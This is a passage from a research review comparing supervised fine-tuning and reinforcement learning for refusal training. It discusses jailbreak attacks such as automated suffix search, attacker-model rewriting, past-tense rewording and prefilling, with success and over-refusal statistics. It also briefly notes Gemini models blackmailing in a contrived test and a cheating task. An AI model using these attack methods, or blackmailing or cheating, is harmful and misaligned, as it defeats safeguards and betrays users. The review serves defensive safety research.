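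R2D2, at the bottom of the table of released models, shows how far a developer can get without a reward model or sampled replies. Mazeika and colleagues trained it from the base version of Mistral 7B, using ordinary chat data together with 180 harmful requests. An automated search kept adding text to these requests to make the current model begin a harmful reply. Training then pushed the other way, with the loss

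$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) \;-\; \log\big(1-\pi_\theta(h \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the request with the added text, $r$ is a fixed refusal and $h$ is the harmful opening that the search was trying to produce. The first term is plain SFT on a refusal. The second makes the harmful opening less likely, so R2D2 isn't a pure SFT model, but it never learned from its own replies.

After R2D2 had been trained for 500 steps, the same kind of automated search succeeded against it only 5.5% of the time. The search succeeded 32.5% of the time against the smallest Llama 2 Chat model and 69.5% against Zephyr, which shares R2D2's base model and chat data. On this attack, training a model to give a single stock refusal to the right prompts worked better than Meta's much larger RLHF effort.

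R2D2's protection was narrow. When an attacker model rewrote the request and explored several versions at once, it succeeded 60.8% of the time on R2D2, almost as often as on Zephyr (66.5%), compared with 9.3% on the Llama 2 Chat model. R2D2 was trained against odd strings of added text, not fluent rewordings, while Meta trained its models against attacks that people wrote. These results fit the view that the training data determine which attacks a refusal survives. RL may also have helped Llama 2 Chat generalize, and this can't be ruled out because no one has published a version of that model trained on Meta's safety data with SFT alone.

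R2D2 also lost some general ability, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The study doesn't report over-refusal.

### Gemini after SFT alone

The strongest recent evidence against a special role for RL comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, an informal research update from 2026. It compares two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One version had only been through pretraining and SFT with Gemini's own training mixture. The other was the production model, which had also been through the later stages, including RL.

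The SFT-only models and the production models scored much the same across the tests, including how often they gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Since both refused harmless prompts at similar rates, the SFT-only models' safety scores don't simply reflect greater caution. The two versions also behaved similarly in moral dilemmas, in a programming task where they could cheat, and on 50,000 prompts from real users. The team had not expected these similarities and concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene if Google wants to change how safe Gemini is.

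This comparison avoids most of the problems with comparing Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, because both models have the same pretrained model and developer, and the SFT model was trained on a serious developer's safety data. It comes closest to directly measuring what the later training stages add to a current commercial model, and they seem to add little to refusal.

The post describes no adaptive jailbreak test, so it doesn't show that SFT refusals are as hard to break. Models that respond similarly to plain requests can differ a lot under attack. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, R2D2 complied with 14.2% of plain requests and a small Qwen chat model with 13.0%, but the 15 attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time on R2D2 and 35.4% on Qwen. The post could have missed a difference this large between the SFT-only and production versions of Gemini.

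The experiment also measures only the net effect of everything after SFT. Companies use RL to improve reasoning and programming as well as safety. If RL for reasoning made Gemini less safe and safety RL reversed this, the two versions would score alike, even though the finished product would be less safe without safety RL.

Readers of the post raised another explanation, that Google may be bad at safety RL. If its safety reward is weak or its prompts are too easy, the result is weak evidence of what RL could do elsewhere. RL would also have little to correct if the SFT model already refused nearly every harmful prompt in training. The Gemini result fits both explanations. The team warned against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

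Outsiders can't easily check such explanations against other released models, because companies seldom say how they trained them. In the discussion of the post, one reader cited Microsoft's early Bing chatbot as an example of poor safety training with RL. Another pointed to speculation that it had been trained only with SFT.

The source of Gemini's SFT data may matter most. One reader asked whether the data included replies from a model given special instructions, since training on such replies is a common way to teach a model good behavior. The post doesn't say who or what wrote the replies. If they came from an earlier Gemini model that had been through RL, SFT could be passing on behavior that model learned through RL.

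Google DeepMind's June 2026 follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, hints that this may be the case. It refers to removing undesirable "rollouts", which usually means replies generated by a model, from the SFT data. It also describes three "hereditary traits" that SFT-only Gemini has and other models don't: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

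In the follow-up, removing replies with an undesirable property also often did surprisingly little to remove that property from the trained model, which complicates the idea that developers can control safety by choosing the right examples. The experiments concern unwanted traits rather than refusal, but they suggest that SFT can pass on more than the visible content of each reply. If an earlier, RL-trained Gemini did write the data, the SFT-only models, like Vicuna, may have inherited the effects of RL without going through it themselves.

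## Experiments that change only the training method

Since 2025, several groups have compared SFT and RL by training copies of one model on the same prompts, mostly using small models. RL did better in most of these experiments, but all of them also changed something besides the method, usually the source of the replies.

### One small model trained four ways

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiment, in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. Their method, TARS, uses RL to train a model to reason in writing about a request before answering it. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that could already follow instructions but didn't write out its reasoning.

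The team began with a short round of SFT as a warm-up. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote four replies to each of 1,000 harmful prompts. The team removed replies with empty reasoning, which left about 3,600 examples. The replies didn't all have to be safe, because the warm-up was only meant to teach the format and give the model varied reasoning to build on.

The team then trained copies of the model on 2,000 other prompts with four methods.

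- RL with reasoning (TARS): the model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and a reward scored them.
- RL without reasoning: the same, but with no written reasoning in either the warm-up or the RL stage.
- SFT with reasoning: the model imitated eight replies to each prompt from DeepSeek-R1.
- DPO with reasoning: the team used the reward to rank DeepSeek-R1's eight replies and formed four pairs of better and worse ones.

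They tried each method with five prompt mixes, which were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% harmful. The harmful prompts included jailbreaks that an automated search had developed against the warmed-up model, so the training data for all four methods contained disguised requests. To discourage over-refusal, they also included some harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

On harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's moderation filter, which scores a text from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm. If $s$ is the highest of these scores, the reward was

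$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s < 0.1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refusal with a score of 0.02 gets a reward of 1, and a set of harmful instructions with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1. On harmless prompts, a general preference model scored how helpful the answer was. Both rewards depended only on the final answer, except that a reply with the wrong reasoning format got no reward.

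The test used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and four types of attack: an automated search for text to add to the request, an automated search for fluent jailbreaks, repeated rewriting by an attacker model, and persuasive rewording. The first three adapted to the copy under attack. HarmBench's own classifier judged the replies, so the RL copies had not trained on the judge's scores. The team measured over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

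RL with reasoning gave the best trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts. RL without reasoning also beat SFT with reasoning, averaged over the four attacks. A larger share of harmful prompts made the RL copies safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. It had little effect on the safety of the SFT and DPO copies. Kim and colleagues report that SFT easily overfitted to prompts like those in training.

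For two of the attacks, the paper gives exact results for the SFT and RL copies that were trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Both copies used written reasoning.

| Attack | Training | Replies with the reasoning format intact (%) | Attacks blocked among those replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for added text | SFT | 91.9 | 82.7 |
| Automated search for added text | RL | 68.7 | 92.8 |
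| Repeated rewriting by an attacker model | SFT | 94.8 | 73.0 |
| Repeated rewriting by an attacker model | RL | 99.9 | 94.5 |

The last column makes RL look slightly better than it was under the automated search, because it excludes replies where the attack broke the reasoning format. That happened in almost a third of the RL replies and 8% of the SFT replies. When the format broke, RL blocked 83.8% of attacks and SFT blocked 78.9%. If these figures are for the automated search, as they appear to be, RL blocked about 90% of attacks overall and SFT about 82%. Under repeated rewriting, RL would lead by about 20 points even if SFT had blocked every attack that broke its format.

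### Why one attack reversed the order

SFT with reasoning blocked more attacks than RL without reasoning under the automated search for added text, but fewer under repeated rewriting.

The search was designed to make each model begin a harmful answer where its reasoning should have started. Sometimes a reasoning model did so, then ended its reasoning and gave a second answer that was safe. The judge read only what came after the end of the reasoning, so it counted the whole reply as safe. A model without reasoning gives only one answer, so the attack succeeds if that answer is harmful.

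The reversal is therefore better evidence about the effect of a reasoning section than about the difference between SFT and RL. It also depends on whether the user can see the reasoning, since a user who can read it gets the harmful text anyway. The experiment had no copy trained with SFT but without reasoning, so it can't show how large RL's lead would be if neither copy reasoned.

### What the comparison didn't match

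SFT may have taught the model some unsafe replies. Kim and colleagues do not describe filtering the DeepSeek-R1 replies for safety in the main SFT runs, and many of the prompts were jailbreaks. If DeepSeek-R1 complied with a jailbreak, SFT trained the model to comply too, whereas RL gave harmful replies a low reward.

As a partial remedy, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write 16 replies to each prompt and used the eight with the highest reward for SFT, but the model still blocked too few attacks. Unsafe replies are therefore probably not the whole explanation. They could still be part of it, because the filter kept eight replies per prompt even if most of the 16 were harmful. If 12 of the replies to a jailbreak were harmful, the best eight would include at least four harmful ones.

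The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is another concern. The team found that it affected the SFT results more than the choice of replies or the amount of training did. The main SFT copies used a rate ten times the warm-up's, and the team suggests that the warm-up's low rate helped the model generalize. The extra SFT runs used either the same high rate or a third of it, which is still more than three times the warm-up's. SFT at a lower rate might have overfitted less.

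SFT and RL used the same number of replies only within a single pass through the prompts. Both made three passes, so RL could learn from up to 48,000 new replies, while SFT saw the same 16,000 three times. The SFT replies also came from a larger model, and this kind of SFT stayed well behind RL in Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments. TARS therefore can't rule out that the difference comes from the data rather than the training method.

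A better test of that view would use SFT on the TARS model's own safe replies. *CHASE* (2026) does something similar. After RL against jailbreaks, its model refused only some of the time. The researchers sampled several replies to each jailbreak and used the best refusals for SFT, together with synthetic refusals and ordinary helpful replies. They report that the model then refused consistently. SFT could do this only because RL had already produced some refusals to imitate, so the experiment is better evidence for combining the methods than for preferring either one.

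SFT also affects how well RL works afterwards. When Kim and colleagues doubled the length of the SFT warm-up and tripled its learning rate, the later RL stage gave a worse trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They attribute this to less varied replies, which left fewer alternatives for RL to reward. A developer who does a lot of SFT first could gain less from RL than TARS did.

### When training covers only harmful prompts

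In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained the model with RL on only harmful prompts, using only the safety reward. The reward soon stopped rising, the replies became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to shoot a goal in football. When the warm-up data included examples with empty reasoning, the model learned to skip its reasoning and give a stock refusal. Adding harmless prompts with a reward for helpfulness largely solved the problem.

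SFT can fail in the same way. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone. Three refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. After the researchers added helpful examples, the best versions refused about 90 to 93% of harmful prompts and 14 to 23% of harmless ones. The mix of prompts can therefore greatly change over-refusal under either method, so Kim and colleagues were right to give every method the same five mixes.

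### When SFT has better data

*Beyond SFT* found a smaller lead for RL, at least over SFT on the best dataset. The study trained copies of two reasoning models with either SFT on STAR-1 or RL on the same prompts, using a general preference model as the reward. It also tried SFT on two other safety datasets, SafeChain and R2D-R1.

The table shows scores on two tests, where higher is safer. On AttaQ, an automated scorer rates replies to adversarial questions from 0 to 1 for harmlessness. The AIR-Bench score is the share of risky requests that the model refuses.

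| Training | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Qwen3, 8 billion: AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

RL beat the best SFT model by 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and by 0.07 on AIR-Bench. The gap between the best and worst SFT datasets was much larger, up to 0.39 on AttaQ. Some of that gap comes from the amount of training rather than the content of the data, because the SFT runs made five passes through STAR-1 and only one through each of the others. Still, a developer using SFT would have gained far more by choosing the right dataset than by switching from STAR-1 to RL.

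The study doesn't measure over-refusal, so RL's lead on AIR-Bench could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse requests of any kind. It also includes no targeted jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about how easily someone can break the models' refusals.

How much STAR-1 helped also depended on the model. It raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the DeepSeek-distilled model but by only 0.02 for Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different architecture. Granite had less room to improve because it started with a higher score, but it had not reached the maximum, since the DeepSeek model finished above it.

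The researchers suspected that the DeepSeek model benefited more because STAR-1's replies came from DeepSeek-R1. To check this, they measured how probable the replies were under each model, using only the 60% of tokens in each reply to which that model gave the lowest probability. These tokens were more probable under the DeepSeek model than under Granite, which fits this explanation, but two models are too few to establish it. RL, which needs no outside replies, improved Granite's scores for most kinds of harm, so a developer without suitable safety data for a model may have more reason to use RL.

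### Practicing harmful reasoning

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) started from the warmed-up TARS model. Their RL method, SEAR, rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. This is meant to make the model examine a suspicious request instead of refusing it immediately.

They also used SFT to train copies of the same starting model on the same prompts, at several learning rates. Trying several rates partly avoids one weakness of the TARS comparison. But they picked the copy with the lowest validation loss, which measures how well a model imitates unseen examples, not how well it resists attacks.

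For the SFT examples, a Qwen model with its refusals removed wrote the harmful reasoning that began each one, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then redirected the reasoning and wrote a safe answer. SFT therefore trained the model to recover from the Qwen model's mistakes rather than its own.

SEAR scored better than SFT on a measure that combines attacks blocked with harmless prompts answered. Kim and Kumar conclude that SFT generalizes worse than RL, especially against jailbreaks. They describe the SFT copy as both compliant and prone to over-refusal, which is hard to reconcile. They averaged the weights of four training runs for SEAR and for each RL model they compared it with, but don't mention doing so for SFT.

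The combined score is also a generous one. If $d$ is the share of attacks blocked and $c$ the share of harmless prompts answered, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

A model that refuses everything ($d=1$, $c=0$) still scores 0.71. SEAR scored 0.930, while RL that rewarded only the final answer, as in TARS, scored 0.892. Both models used RL, but the choice of reward made a noticeable difference.

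The same study gives some evidence on whether RL can teach recovery without special examples. It tested models on one set of requests after another model had written the first few sentences of harmful reasoning. The answers of the RL model with the ordinary reward scored 0.869 out of 1 for safety, and SEAR's scored 0.901. The untrained Qwen3 model scored only 0.610, but it had a different base. There is no SFT result for this test, so the advantage may not be specific to RL.

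### Where SFT did as well as RL

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, trained three reasoning models with several existing methods, including TARS. Every method except STAR-1, which came with its own dataset, used the same data recipe. One of the SFT methods taught the models to analyze the user's intent before answering. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a fixed set of jailbreaks, then the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

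| Training | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters (%) | Qwen3, 1.7 billion (%) | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 62.3 / 0.8 | 70.9 / 2.4 | 68.7 / 4.0 |
| SFT on intent analysis | 56.1 / 7.2 | 22.3 / 3.6 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 21.3 / 10.0 | 21.8 / 26.0 | 49.4 / 22.2 |
| Standard RL (GRPO) | 38.5 / 4.8 | 31.4 / 5.0 | 42.5 / 4.8 |
| TARS (RL) | 35.3 / 8.0 | 26.7 / 6.2 | 44.6 / 7.6 |
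| RAPO (SFT, then RL) | 7.4 / 9.6 | 15.8 / 8.8 | 5.6 / 6.4 |

TARS did about 21 points better than SFT on intent analysis with the largest model, but about 4 points worse with each of the others. STAR-1 resisted jailbreaks better than TARS on both Qwen models, but it also over-refused more, especially on the smaller one. Neither SFT nor ordinary RL was consistently better.

TARS may look worse here partly because the judge read the model's reasoning as well as its answer, while the TARS reward covers only the answer. RAPO did much better on all three models. It rewards both a safety assessment at the start of the reasoning and a suitable final answer.

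The effect of RL is also hard to isolate in RAPO's results. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rate was 36.1% after the SFT stage and 15.8% after RL. But the RL stage added 300 jailbreaks from WildTeaming, the project that also produced the WildJailbreak test. More SFT on those jailbreaks might have achieved some of the same improvement.

The adaptive tests also gave mixed results. An attacker model that repeatedly rewrote its requests succeeded 14% of the time against the small Qwen model trained with SFT on intent analysis, and 17% against the same model trained with RAPO. Against the DeepSeek model, it succeeded 39% of the time after SFT and 15% after RAPO.

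### Matched comparisons on larger models

Few matched comparisons use models with more than 8 billion parameters. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They ran both SFT and standard RL on the same 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless but likely to trigger refusals, and 3,000 mathematical.

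The paper's own method, RECAP, is RL in which the model sometimes has to continue from deliberately flawed reasoning. For some harmful prompts, another model writes the start of the reasoning as if it were going to help. For some harmless prompts, the reasoning starts out overcautious. The model must overcome this start to earn a high reward, and training updates are computed only on the tokens it writes itself.

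RECAP improved safety on direct harmful requests by more than 3% over every other method tested, including SFT, and by 24% when the test also supplied harmful reasoning. Compared with standard RL, it improved safety by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. It was also more helpful than standard RL on harmless prompts that look harmful.

Both methods used RL, so the lead over standard RL shows how much the bad beginnings helped. The lead over SFT is harder to interpret because the SFT model never practiced recovering from such beginnings. A fairer comparison would include examples of recovery in the SFT data, as Qi and colleagues did.

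Large companies could run such tests on much stronger models. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other to give the most helpful safe answer, so the experiment did not compare SFT with RL.

### The comparisons side by side

The table also includes three comparisons from earlier sections: *AlphaAlign*, Han and colleagues' on-policy consistency training, and Liu and colleagues' tests of reasoning models. RL or another on-policy method did better in most rows, but its lead varies widely. In the table, only Liu and colleagues compared RL with SFT on the model's own replies.

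| Study | Base models | What was matched | What was not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (TARS) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Starting model, prompts, replies per pass | Source of replies, number of fresh replies, learning rate | RL blocked about 8 points more attacks of one type and at least 20 of another |
| *Beyond SFT* | DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion; Qwen3, 8 billion | Starting model, prompts | Source of replies; no test of over-refusal | RL ahead of the best SFT by 0.02 to 0.07 |
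| Kim and Kumar (SEAR) | Warmed-up TARS model, 1.5 billion | Starting model, prompts | Source of replies, averaging of runs | RL ahead on a combined score |
| Wei, Zhang and colleagues (standard RL against SFT on intent analysis) | Qwen3, 8 and 1.7 billion; DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | Starting model, data recipe | Source of replies | RL ahead by 18 points on one model, SFT by 9 and 2 on the others |
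| Peng and colleagues (RECAP) | DeepSeek distilled, 8 and 14 billion | Starting model, prompts | Practice at recovering from bad reasoning | RECAP ahead of SFT by over 3% on direct requests |
| *AlphaAlign* (against SFT on safety reasoning) | Qwen, 3 and 7 billion; Llama, 3 billion | Starting model, source of harmful prompts | Number of prompts and replies, reward for helpfulness | RL ahead by 2 to 7 points |
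| Han and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion; gpt-oss, 20 billion | Starting model, prompts | Number of replies, learning rate | On-policy training ahead by 17 and 11 points under adaptive attack, with a tie on gpt-oss |
| Liu and colleagues (RL against SFT on the model's own replies) | Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion; DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | Starting model, model that wrote the replies | Freshness of replies; the classifier used for the reward also judged the test | RL ahead by 4 to 10 points, with over-refusal 4 to 11 points higher |

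## Rewordings and new kinds of harm

A harmful request can be unfamiliar to a model because it describes a familiar harm in new words, or because it involves a kind of harm missing from the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse using only direct requests for help breaking into accounts. A roundabout question about getting into a neighbor's email would test whether the refusal extends to new wording, and a plain request for help with blackmail would test whether it extends to a new kind of harm.

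Researchers often call tests of rewordings and tests of new kinds of harm "out-of-distribution", but models trained by SFT on ordinary refusals seem to refuse plainly worded requests for new kinds of harm much more reliably than disguised requests for familiar ones. Some tests with new requests are neither type. Han and colleagues, for example, held out some requests in their consistency training experiment, but these came from the same collection as the training requests.

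### Requests in the past tense

The best-known test of rewording changes little more than the tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted it as a success if any attempt got a harmful reply. They then did the same with the future tense. These are the attack success rates, with GPT-4 as the judge:

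| Model | Direct request (%) | Past tense (%) | Future tense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 78 | 56 |
| R2D2, 7 billion | 23 | 98 | 94 |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt worked for 57% of the requests. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, the chance that all 20 attempts would fail on a given request would be about one in 20 million. All 20 failed on about 12 of the 100 requests, so the past tense works very well on most requests and hardly at all on a few.

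Whether a reworded request gets past refusal depends partly on the kind of harm. The past tense worked almost every time on hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telltale words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. Supporters of RL expect SFT to tie refusal to surface features like these, but most of the models in the table had also gone through RLHF.

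R2D2, which was trained against automated attacks, did worst. So neither RLHF nor adversarial training closed the gap. The study doesn't include a matched model trained only with SFT, so it's unclear whether SFT alone would have left a wider gap.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two explanations for why the future tense works less well. The safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. The first explanation concerns only what the safety data covers. The second fits with *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which found that after both SFT and DPO, a model's internal activity on a jailbreak is closer to its activity on safe requests.

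The gap also appeared in the input filters that OpenAI had put in front of its o1 reasoning models. The filters blocked 78% of the present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. Some summaries of o1's reasoning included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was historical.

### Adding the missing wording to the training data

If the problem is coverage, adding past-tense requests to the training data should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests with the same stock refusal and ran SFT on these pairs, mixed with ordinary conversations. To vary the share of refusals, they kept the number of refusals fixed and changed the number of conversations from roughly 900 to roughly 19,300. They tested on the other 50 harmful requests.

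| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

A small amount of SFT therefore fixed a weakness that OpenAI's original training, including RLHF, had left. The test requests differed from the training requests, so the model had learned something about the wording that carried over to other requests. This is good evidence that the original data lacked suitable examples, but it isn't evidence that SFT is better than RL, because the experiment didn't include RL training on the same past-tense prompts.

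The drawback was over-refusal, measured as the share of 100 borderline but harmless requests that the model refused. Even the 5% mix, which best balanced blocking attacks against mistaken refusals, made the model refuse 22% of these harmless requests. A model that had only learned to refuse requests in the past tense would also block every attack, so a better test would include harmless questions about history.

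*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) repeated the experiment on four open models and added DPO. Each table cell gives the past-tense attack success rate, then the over-refusal rate on a set of harmless requests chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Original (%) | SFT, 5% refusals (%) | SFT, 30% refusals (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 42 / 28.9 | 21 / 50.8 | 3 / 80.3 | 38 / 33.2 |
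| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51 / 12.9 | 47 / 38.8 | 0 / 98.5 | 49 / 15.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 38 / 70.5 | 0 / 89.0 | 0 / 94.9 | 37 / 66.8 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 28 / 43.5 | 21 / 57.9 | 8 / 91.8 | 25 / 48.3 |

The fix worked much less well here. With 5% refusals in the data, the Qwen model was almost as vulnerable as before, but it refused three times as many harmless requests. With 30%, it blocked every attack but refused nearly everything in the over-refusal test. On Gemma, the 5% mix stopped the attack but cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 72.2 to 43.1. Including refusals of a wording in the data can stop attacks that use it, but the right amount depends heavily on the model.

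DPO barely changed either number, which suggests it had little effect on how the models handled such requests. We can attribute this to the method only if its preference pairs covered past-tense requests as thoroughly as the SFT data did. DPO also learns from fixed pairs, so we can't infer from its weak result how RL on newly generated replies would do.

The main method in *ASGuard* also uses SFT on past-tense refusals, but during training it temporarily dampens the parts of the model that contribute to successful past-tense attacks. On Llama, it cut the attack success rate to 8%, with over-refusal at 66.8%. It also lowered the success rates of two attacks that the training had not targeted, from 15% to 1% for an automated search for added text and from 30% to 15% for a jailbreak called LogiBreak. Over-refusal more than doubled, so general caution probably accounts for some of the improvement.

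SFT can also teach refusal too narrowly. Park and colleagues appear to have trained a separate copy of Llama against each of those two attacks. Ordinary SFT against LogiBreak cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 0%, but refusals of plain toxic requests also fell, from 88.5% to 59.3%, which a test on LogiBreak alone would have missed. Over-refusal dropped to 1.6%. That copy seems to have learned to refuse requests disguised by LogiBreak and to answer more of the undisguised ones.

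### When a rewording changes the request

A question about how people did something harmful is not always a request for help doing it. A historian might ask it, and a general answer may be of little use to an attacker. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of o1's replies were less specific than an attacker would want. The past-tense success rate they measured on GPT-4o also depended on the judge. It was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with a Llama model.

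Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, studied this problem across 11 kinds of attack. They collected 330 replies from GPT-4o mini that contained no stock refusal, and labeled a reply as a success only if the model had understood the harmful intent and answered the original request completely. Of the 330 replies, 73 met this standard. The judging method from the past-tense study counted 138 as successes, 55 of them correctly.

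We can't use these numbers to correct the past-tense figures, because Huang and colleagues ran the past-tense method with a weaker judge model and deliberately excluded easy cases. But the numbers do show how a rewording can drift from the original request and still count as a successful attack. When the team retested the 11 attacks with a stricter judge, methods that restate or break up the request often did much worse than their inventors had reported.

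Drift adds noise to a comparison of SFT and RL, and it can also bias the result. Suppose an RL model has learned to answer the harmless part of an ambiguous question, while an SFT model gives a stock refusal. A lenient judge would count the RL model's answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer was harmless and more useful than the stock refusal.

### Rewording attacks on newer models

In Huang and colleagues' retest of four Llama models and eight GPT models, attack success rates generally fell with each release. Some small models also had low rates, but often because they couldn't follow the attack's instructions well enough to produce a useful answer.

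Past-tense requests were still a problem for some models in 2025. In a joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) found Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 less robust to jailbreaks than its own o3 and o4-mini. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that the Claude models were particularly vulnerable to past-tense requests. In its example, they refused to promote racism but gave detailed information about historical tactics for promoting it. Whether that reply counts as a failure depends on its details. OpenAI also says that in one scenario the Claude models were on par with o3 once the automated judge's errors were corrected.

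Conley and Chang ran a wider test for *Proprietary Problems*, a May 2026 report from the security vendor Cisco. They sent 2,006 adversarial prompts to each of 15 closed models. Success rates ranged from 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% for the weakest model, with GPT-5.4 at 2.74%. Gentle paraphrasing was among the three most effective ways of altering a prompt, though single prompts seldom worked on the strongest models.

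Attackers who could keep rephrasing did better against both models, with success rates of 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Combining disguises can also help attackers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found that combined techniques got past the RL-trained gpt-oss in 71.4% of tests, compared with 14.3% for a single technique.

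These results show progress on rewordings but not what caused it, because companies have changed their data, training methods and models at the same time. A setting can also matter as much as training. In the Cisco test, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of repeated attacks by 44.83 percentage points.

### Distance from the training examples

Past-tense tests compare two wordings, so they don't show how quickly refusal weakens as requests become less like the training data. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, seminar talk, May 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure this. It reduces the model's numerical representations of prompts to fewer dimensions, then uses the distance between two representations to measure how different the prompts are.

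Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learn through SFT to refuse 47 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 80,000 examples. These 47 were chosen because many other prompts lie close to them. The test uses 2,999 other prompts at varied distances from the training prompts, and another language model judges the answers.

The design can directly test the coverage view. If refusal rates fall steadily with distance, a few well-placed examples in each region should help more than many examples in one. If refusals spread evenly to distant prompts, the model must have learned something broader than the examples. Training a second copy with RL on the same 47 prompts would show whether its refusals spread further, as supporters of RL predict.

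However, such a distance combines differences in wording with differences in the kind of harm. A story about hacking may be far from a plain hacking request and close to a story about poisoning because of its style. Wang's measure would need labels for the kind of harm to distinguish tests of rewording from tests of new kinds of harm.

A model may recognize that a prompt far from its training data is harmful and still fail to refuse it. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that refusal training generalized poorly to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Results improved a lot when they sampled several replies and kept the best one. They conclude that the model already had enough safety knowledge but often failed to use it.

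Sampling several replies automatically raises the chance that at least one is safe. If a model gives a safe reply to a jailbreak 20% of the time, at least one of eight replies is safe 83% of the time. Still, a model that refuses 20% of the time produces plenty of refusals for RL to reward, and just as many for SFT if the developer filters the samples and trains on the safe ones.

### Kinds of harm missing from training

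Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, tested refusals on new kinds of harm by leaving whole categories out of the training data. They used a Chinese collection with 36 categories of harmful questions and an English one with 13. They trained models on a total of 240 questions from 18 of the Chinese categories and seven of the English ones.

The team compared two kinds of SFT that both used these questions and almost the same number of tokens. Ordinary SFT paired the questions with standard refusals and added general conversations. Safe-role SFT, which the paper calls SSRFT, taught the model to reply as an imaginary person who is honest, kind and principled. A larger model played this person, answering questions from personality and values surveys and then responding to everyday scenarios built from them. It also wrote the refusals in character, often explaining what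 was wrong with the request.

The table shows results on the Chinese collection for four models that had not been through instruction training, though LRC-4B had learned from a model that had. Each cell gives the attack success rate after ordinary SFT, then after safe-role SFT. Two-thirds of the plain questions in the test came from categories missing from training.

| Model | Plain questions (%) | Jailbreak prompts (%) | Plain questions with prefilling (%) |
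|---|---|---|---|
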